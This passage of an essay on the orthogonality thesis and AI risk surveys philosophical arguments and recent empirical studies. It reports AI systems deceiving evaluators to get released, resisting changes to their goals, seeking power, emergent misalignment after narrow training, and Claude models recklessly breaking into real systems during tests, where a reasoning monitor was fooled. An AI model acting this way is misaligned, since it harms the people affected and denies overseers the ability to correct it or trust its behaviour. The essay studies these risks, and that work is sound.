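Müller and Cannon consider two extra assumptions that might rescue the argument. One is relativism about goals. If no goal is better than any other, a superintelligence has nothing to find out by reflecting on its goals, and the orthogonality thesis holds even for general intelligence. They object that the warning would then lose its force, because human extinction would be a "risk" by one person's ethics and a good outcome by another's, and the two people could not even discuss it. They add that nobody who gives the argument has stated or defended this assumption.

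Häggström calls this a straw man, because he is very sceptical of moral realism and still argues about ethics almost every day. He has a point, since people who want to go on living can warn each other about a danger without first agreeing that survival is objectively good.

The other repair is moral insight without motivation, where the AI knows that its goals are wrong but has no motive to change course. Müller and Cannon ask whether such insight is possible, whether a superintelligence could lack motivation altogether, and whether it would be dangerous if it did. Their doubt about moral insight is serious and depends on the debate about moral internalism. The questions about an AI with no motivation at all are irrelevant, since a paperclip maximizer lacks only moral motivation. Müller and Cannon also say that this repair makes the orthogonality thesis unnecessary, but an AI that understands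 morality perfectly and pursues paperclips anyway is the kind of agent that is possible according to the thesis.

In their conclusion, Müller and Cannon say that they could well be wrong, that existential risk from AI is worth investigating, and that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström answers that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence, and goes through the four possibilities about reflecting on goals. He rules out an AI that cannot reflect on its goals, because a superintelligence can by definition do whatever humans can. He also rules out one that revises its goals without acting on the change, because an AI's goal is what it acts to achieve. He leaves open whether a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals, and suspects that it may depend on the design.

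That leaves the possibility that it would reflect on its goal but never revise it. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximizer to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it would judge each option by how many paperclips would result. By that criterion, keeping its current goal is nearly always better.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent AI couldn't rise above its narrow view and judge the two goals by some more fundamental measure of value. Häggström replied that an AI that did so never had the goal of maximizing paperclips. Its goal was something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then switch".

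An agent can sometimes have an instrumental reason to give up its final goal, but that reason comes from the goal it is giving up. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI, which wants to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the paperclip maximizer and reads its source code. If the captive refuses to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the captive agrees, the captor will make and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the captive rewrites its own goal. This might not work on an agent that follows functional decision theory, a newer and controversial account of rational choice that its inventors designed partly to resist blackmail.

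Häggström then distinguishes two senses in which a thought can be "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible to an AI that can consider whether the thought is true, and strongly accessible if the AI can also conclude that it is true. All the thoughts about ethics are weakly accessible to a superintelligence. They may not all be strongly accessible, because intelligence also helps an agent avoid false conclusions. For example, a more intelligent agent should be less able to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

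One of the ten closed thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the thought is false, because keeping everything else equal means keeping the number of wins the same. If it means more violations of the Ten Commandments, the program can recognize that the thought is true without caring about it. The program would have to care only if the Moral Realism Tall Order were true.

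Häggström admits that his answer to Lindenfors has "a bit of circularity". It assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal, such as maximizing paperclips. That assumption is part of the theory he is defending and would be false if the Tall Order were true. His answer can still meet the charge that no single meaning of "intelligence" fits both premises, because that requires only a consistent description of an agent that fits both. But he would need an independent argument to persuade someone who believes that such agents can't exist.

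### Being able to change a goal and wanting to

Dung makes a similar but shorter reply. He says a superintelligence could probably revise its final goal but might have no motive to, because a change would usually make things worse by the standard of its present goal.

An obvious objection is that people often revise their final goals. One of Dung's two answers is that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is a very thin account of human goals, since it treats a parent's love for a child as a means of satisfying some drive.

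Dung's other answer is better. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system learns to get as much reward as it can, and the developers choose what earns reward. He argues that a system can become excellent at collecting almost any reward, even a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because that scored points. Their goals come from a source separate from their skill, which may not be true of people. Dung leaves open whether this would hold for a superintelligence's broad abilities, or for systems trained in other ways.

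Häggström and Dung both rely on goal-content integrity. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) denies that rationality requires it. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day without pressing it, and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall. She never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time. A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the paper replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping that goal is a necessary means to getting one.

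Whether an agent tries to keep its goal depends largely on how it scores the future. An agent that maximises the total value of future states, judged by its present values, normally tries to keep its goal. If it instead judges each state by the values it will have at that time, it would like to switch at once to whatever goal is easiest to satisfy. Southan says his argument assumes neither scoring rule, and that a goal stops mattering once the agent has dropped it.

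The critic seems to be right about the usual paperclip maximizer, because that agent wants as many paperclips as possible over all time and can foresee that dropping this goal would mean fewer. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also finds that instrumental rationality favours keeping one's desires, even if they are chosen at random. If Southan and his colleagues are right, they have shown only that a rational agent may drop its goal. They give no reason to expect it to adopt morality instead.

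### Vague and conflicting goals

Häggström's reasoning works best for an agent with one precise goal, but even "maximize paperclips" isn't precise. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether the goal covers staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that nobody can use because all the people and paper have been turned into paperclips. Nobody could program every answer in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its final goal is.

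This leads to what Petersen calls "Hume's dilemma". If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, the reason seems to reveal a deeper goal that was the final one all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything. Petersen's solution is coherence, which is how well all of an agent's goals and beliefs fit together, when any of them can be revised. A goal that both requires and forbids very small paperclips has to change somehow, and he thinks coherence can guide the change while being too formal to count as a goal itself.

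Conflicting goals raise the same problem. In *Machines learning values* (2020), Petersen invents scores for the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia.

| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Harvard wins by 67 to 61 with weights of 5, 3 and 2, but Columbia wins by 69 to 61 with weights of 3, 3 and 4. The three goals don't determine the weights, so Raiffa has to work out what he wants and can't choose by asking which job best serves his present goal.

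Müller and Cannon's case is strongest for an agent like Raiffa, who can assess his goals by a standard that doesn't come from any single one of them. Häggström treats human flexibility about goals as a sign of confusion rather than of greater intelligence. This is too hasty, because an AI might well have goals as untidy as ours.

An AI with coherent goals need not be moral, however. Petersen argues that an AI trying to make its goals coherent would consider what its designers wanted, see no sharp line between their goals and other people's, and end up weighing everyone's. But an AI can use people's wishes as evidence of what "paperclip" means without caring about their other wishes. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at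 about 30 per cent, and his argument doesn't cover an AI with a goal simple enough to specify in advance. The goals an agent reaches by seeking coherence depend on the goals it starts with, and an agent that starts with bad goals may reconcile them without improving them.

The ability to question one's goals can also be dangerous. On Reid Blackman's podcast episode *Existentialist Risk*, the philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue that a machine with general intelligence would be free to reject whatever values we gave it, including good ones. So even if both premises are about general intelligence, Müller and Cannon need a further reason to think that reflection would lead an AI to values that are safe for us.

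### Instrumental intelligence across many environments

Müller and Cannon quote the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". This is still instrumental intelligence, but it is far broader than skill at Go. Armstrong openly uses the word this way. In *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* he says that "efficiency" would be a better term, and that by "superintelligence" he means a superefficient algorithm.

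The argument no longer equivocates if both premises use this meaning. To escape human control, an AI might need to predict people, write software, obtain money and design better machines. These skills help with almost any goal, and none requires the AI to ask whether its goal is worth having. Good's argument about machines that design better machines depends only on skill at design. The singularity claim is also stronger than necessary, since there is a risk if a superintelligence *could* escape control, whether or not every one would.

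*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* states the case using means-ends reasoning alone. If agents with most possible final goals would tend to seek power, then before deploying a capable agent, we shouldn't be extremely confident that it won't seek power. This version of the argument doesn't assume that the AI is unable to think about ethics.

Müller and Cannon could still be right that nobody can build an agent with such broad abilities without also making it care about the results of its own reflection. They allow that a continuum may exist between narrow instrumental intelligence and unlimited reflection on goals, and that a "middle way" may be technically possible. Whether it is possible depends on how AI systems acquire their abilities and goals, and we can't learn that from the definition of "intelligence".

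## Garfinkel's case that the thesis says little about how likely disaster is

Ben Garfinkel accepts the orthogonality thesis. He discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2020, when he was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (transcript titled *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). When the interviewer raised the objection that anything smart enough to turn everyone into paperclips should know that it shouldn't, Garfinkel answered with the thesis. He later wrote on a forum that he did not disagree with the thesis or with instrumental convergence as people usually state them. He objects that many writers treat the two as nearly enough to establish a high risk of catastrophe.

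### Goals and abilities that develop together

In many accounts of AI risk, researchers make AI more and more intelligent while others try to work out how to give it the right goals, and disaster follows if the intelligence comes first. In a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel described a typical story in which the owner of a paperclip factory finds a superintelligent AI on his doorstep with a slot for a goal, and puts in "maximize paperclip production". Garfinkel objected that in machine learning, developers usually choose a goal or a source of feedback first, and the system becomes capable by training on it.

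By 2020 Garfinkel had developed this into his claim of entanglement, that giving a system goals and making it capable are in practice one intertwined process. He uses "goal" loosely, saying that a system has a goal if it is useful to explain its behaviour as an attempt to do something. A simple thermostat contains a metal strip that expands with heat and cuts off the current at a certain temperature. The strip makes the thermostat act as if it were trying to keep the temperature steady, and also enables it to do so. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue wrote rules and search procedures that made it try to win and also made it good at winning. A system that learns from rewards starts out acting more or less at random, and acquires something like a goal only as it acquires skill.

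Garfinkel's main example is a robot that cleans houses. Suppose developers train it in simulation and reward it for reducing dust. It will throw out dusty valuables and rip open sofa cushions for the dust inside. The developers could also penalise it for throwing out the wrong things, but they would find it very hard to specify those things in code. They won't have a robot worth selling until they develop better methods, such as having the robot learn from human ratings or from watching a human cleaner. These methods come from research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals we intend.

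If so, developers face less of a deadline for getting a system's goals right, because they can't make the system useful without making progress on them. They would also see the torn cushions long before they had a "superintelligent dust destroyer". The interviewer asked whether this was true only of narrow machines. Garfinkel replied that generality is a matter of degree. He imagined the robot also handling shopping, email and even the planning of military invasions, and saw no reason why its abilities would advance without progress on its goals.

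How entangled a system's goals and abilities are depends on how developers build it. In *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo imagines a process with one part that builds in intelligence and another that builds in goals, and asks whether each part could vary greatly without much effect on how well the other works. This is possible for a plain search through possible moves in a game, where reversing the sign of every score produces a program that is very good at losing. Deep Blue doesn't meet this condition, because its designers filled it with chess-specific rules of thumb that would have to change along with its goal. Garfinkel has suggested, though, that a minus sign in the right place might still make Deep Blue fairly good at losing. Goals and abilities are also hard to separate in ordinary machine learning, where a system that trains only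 on a very simple task never acquires complex skills.

But Ngo thinks they may be mostly separate when developers first train a model on a huge amount of text and then shape its goals in a second stage of training. Companies make today's language models this way, so entanglement may be weaker in the most important systems than in Garfinkel's examples.

Even if goals and abilities develop together, the goals may be dangerous. Ngo predicts that agents training on hard tasks in rich environments will come to value survival, resources and power for their own sake, because agents with those goals will score better.

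Dung's argument that reinforcement learning can make a system excellent at collecting almost any reward is compatible with Garfinkel's. Dung compares separate training runs, in which different rewards produce systems with different skills, whereas Garfinkel describes how the goal and the skill emerge together in a single run. The dust robot fits both accounts, since it gets better at pursuing a bad goal while its developers watch. Dung's argument supports the claim that skilled agents with bad goals are possible, and Garfinkel's is a reason to doubt that developers would finish and release one.

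### Aeroplanes with open windows

Garfinkel's other argument is about how people use instrumental convergence. They reason that because most goals would lead an AI to do terrible things if it pursued them effectively enough, an effective AI will probably do terrible things.

Garfinkel answers that most possible aeroplanes have at least one window open. If a plane has 100 windows and each can be open or closed, there are 2<sup>100</sup> combinations (about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>), and every window is closed in only one of them. It would be silly to predict on this basis that engineers will build planes with open windows. Similarly, most preferences he could have about how the matter in a room is arranged would involve tearing up everything in it, but he has no wish to do that.

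To predict what people will build, we need to know whether the development process favours harmless designs. Garfinkel thinks it does for AI. He expects progress to be gradual enough for developers to notice problems early, and entanglement to stop them from accidentally making something both very capable and very badly misaligned. He also thinks that small changes to a neural network usually change its behaviour only slightly, so developers can work towards what they want step by step, though he says he is no expert on this.

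An invented example shows how much the risk depends on the selection process. Suppose there are 10,000 candidate systems with different goals, and 9,900 of them are harmful. Developers test them all, never reject a harmless one, and release one at random from those that pass.

| Harmful systems that the test lets through | Harmful systems that pass | Harmless systems that pass | Chance that the released system is harmful |
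|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990 | 100 | about 91% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 100 | about 1% |

The orthogonality thesis could be true in both cases, and it tells us nothing about how many harmful systems the test lets through.

The proportion of harmful candidates does matter. If only half of them were harmful, the worse test would leave a risk of about 9 per cent instead of 91. A commenter on Ngo's post defends counting goals by imagining a strange, loaded, many-sided die. If you learn that every symbol but one is bad, the commenter argues, you should worry more about the next roll, even though you know the symbols aren't equally likely. That is right for someone who knows nothing about how the die is loaded, but developers know quite a lot about how they train their systems, so the count should matter less to them.

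Ngo also doubts anyone has shown that the vast majority of goals are harmful. People can want to put a strawberry on a plate without wanting to take over the world, and he can easily imagine an AI with such a limited goal. The commenter replied that people may seem harmless only because they have little power or because they share other people's values.

A more serious weakness of the aeroplane comparison is that an AI's goals are much harder to see than an open window. An AI with bad goals might behave well during tests so that people would release it. Garfinkel replies that if progress is gradual, clumsy attempts at deception will come before catastrophic ones. He mentions a robotic gripper that learned to look as if it was holding an object when it wasn't. He says that even if 90 per cent of deceptions succeeded, people would catch some once many systems were in use. If 50 attempts were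 independent, the chance that all would succeed is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5 per cent. But copies of a single model could all fool the same test in the same way, so the attempts might be far from independent. Garfinkel accepts that his reply gets weaker the more suddenly AI improves.

### Goals that are nearly right

Garfinkel concedes that entanglement does not remove the danger. His arguments work best against obviously bad goals, and an AI's goals might be only subtly wrong. He borrows Paul Christiano's example of an AI that plans cities. Nobody would use one whose plans were incoherent, so developers would have to make some progress on alignment first. But they might make just enough for the plans to look sensible, and still miss faults that might take decades to appear. Garfinkel calls this an "unhappy valley".

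An AI's goals might also match ours in the situations it trained on but differ in others. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people now use birth control. Garfinkel said in the interview that he didn't fully understand the argument that something similar would happen to AI. He thought that longer and more varied training might fix the problem, but had no firm view.

Finally, some developers may not care about preventing harm. No sane person would keep training the dust robot after seeing what it did, but someone who wanted to cause destruction might. Then there would be a deadline after all, the day such a person could first build a capable system with a terrible goal.

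### From "possible" to "likely"

One reader of the interview replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the orthogonality thesis is still an essential part of any argument about AI risk, even though the argument needs other premises too. Garfinkel had not denied this. If every highly intelligent AI had to be moral, we wouldn't need to fear one with bad goals. But the argument only requires that a superintelligence could have *some* dangerous goal, and Dung notes that the full thesis may be a stronger claim than that. Other risks don't depend on the thesis, since a robot with good goals could still set a house on fire by accident.

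Christian Tarsney's paper *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* lays out the other premises. One is that most goals favour seeking power. Another is that giving an AI the right goals is hard, or at least that it is hard to be sure of success before deployment. Together with the thesis, these support his conclusion that we shouldn't be *extremely* confident beforehand that a new agent won't seek power. The argument for catastrophe needs one more premise, that a superhuman agent seeking power would be catastrophically dangerous.

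This conclusion is careful but weak, since people who put the risk at 5 per cent and at 95 per cent could both accept it. Tarsney isn't sure how much weight the whole argument deserves, because it is unclear whether alignment will be hard. To define what most goals would favour, he imagines an agent whose goals are drawn at random in a way that treats every outcome alike. This represents complete ignorance about the agent's goals, but Garfinkel uses the example of aeroplanes to argue that we aren't completely ignorant about the things we build.

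*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses people who worry about AI of asserting one of two strong claims, then retreating to a modest one when challenged. The modest claim is that intelligent agents with bad goals are possible. A stronger claim is that there is a substantial chance we will build one. The strongest is that intelligence and goals have almost no relationship, which would make a good outcome extremely unlikely.

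Bostrom and Armstrong mostly don't confuse what is possible with what is likely. Bostrom writes about how "possible agents can freely vary", and in a footnote he separates what is possible from what is easy to build. His thesis is still easy to misread, because his picture of two axes at right angles is easier to remember than the word "possible", and statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Armstrong concludes that we can't rely on an AI to be moral just because it is superintelligent. The essay reads this as a claim about the size of the risk, but it follows from the modest thesis, because if an intelligent agent can be immoral, its intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that it is moral.

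The charge applies better to some later writers. The essay quotes a paper on protecting the food supply from global catastrophes, which cites Bostrom in describing a superintelligence's goals as "essentially arbitrary". Bostrom's argument doesn't support that, since engineers don't choose goals arbitrarily. But the essay goes too far when it says that arguments about possibility have virtually no bearing on likelihood, because they remove one reason for thinking the risk is zero.

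### Evidence from trained models

Researchers have begun to measure some of what Garfinkel had to guess at in 2020. If goals and abilities develop together, one might expect more capable models to have more similar values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found this in the preferences that language models state. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model preferred. They then estimated how much each model valued each outcome. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ<sup>2</sup>, and the probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

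Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>y</sub><sup>2</sup>)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model picks *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

The models' utilities became more alike as their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went up. This suggests that a new model built in the usual way is likely to have values like those of other capable models, but it doesn't show that a capable model with different values is impossible. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the cause is overlapping training data rather than intelligence itself. Testing this would require comparing equally capable models trained on very different data.

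The values the models share aren't all good, either. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The team could also retrain a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, so a model's values are not fixed once it becomes capable.

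In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents looked for ways to use later training to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception and flattery. The agents' methods improved the models' scores on safety tests and preserved their measured capabilities, and the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. This fits Ngo's suggestion that goals and abilities may be mostly separate in the second stage of training. Anthropic warns that abilities it didn't measure may have suffered, and that it didn't test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks. The result suggests that developers can correct some bad behaviour with little loss of ability, which is relevant to how likely disaster is. It also gives modest support to the claim that models of similar ability can have different goals, if behaviour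 on these tests is a good guide to goals.

Garfinkel's idea that small changes have small effects has fared worse. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) describe this result and report the same effect in other conditions, including reinforcement learning on models that reason before they answer.

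Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, investigated why a model trained to misbehave on one narrow task can come to misbehave more generally. Experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict this. The researchers had to add an extra term to the training objective to confine the misbehaviour to the narrow task. General misalignment fitted the training data better and was more robust to disturbance. These findings bear on likelihood because they concern which goals training tends to produce. They show a kind of entanglement between one bad behaviour and others, rather than between goals and ability. This entanglement makes accidents more likely because developers can change far more than they meant to.

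Garfinkel's case also depends on developers noticing bad behaviour before it does harm. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. It found no sign that they had any goal beyond their assigned task.

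These models were more like the dust robot, which does its task and disregards everything else, than the paperclip maximizer with its alien goal, except that they were already very capable. So the incidents provide little evidence about which agents are possible, but they do provide evidence about how likely developers are to miss a dangerous flaw. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. One kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the worst incident because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the systems were simulated.

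Some evidence also supports Garfinkel's expectation that developers will correct the problems they notice. When Anthropic recreated parts of the worst incident in a simulation, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. It says nobody yet knows how to build tests that reliably show how an AI will behave in real use.
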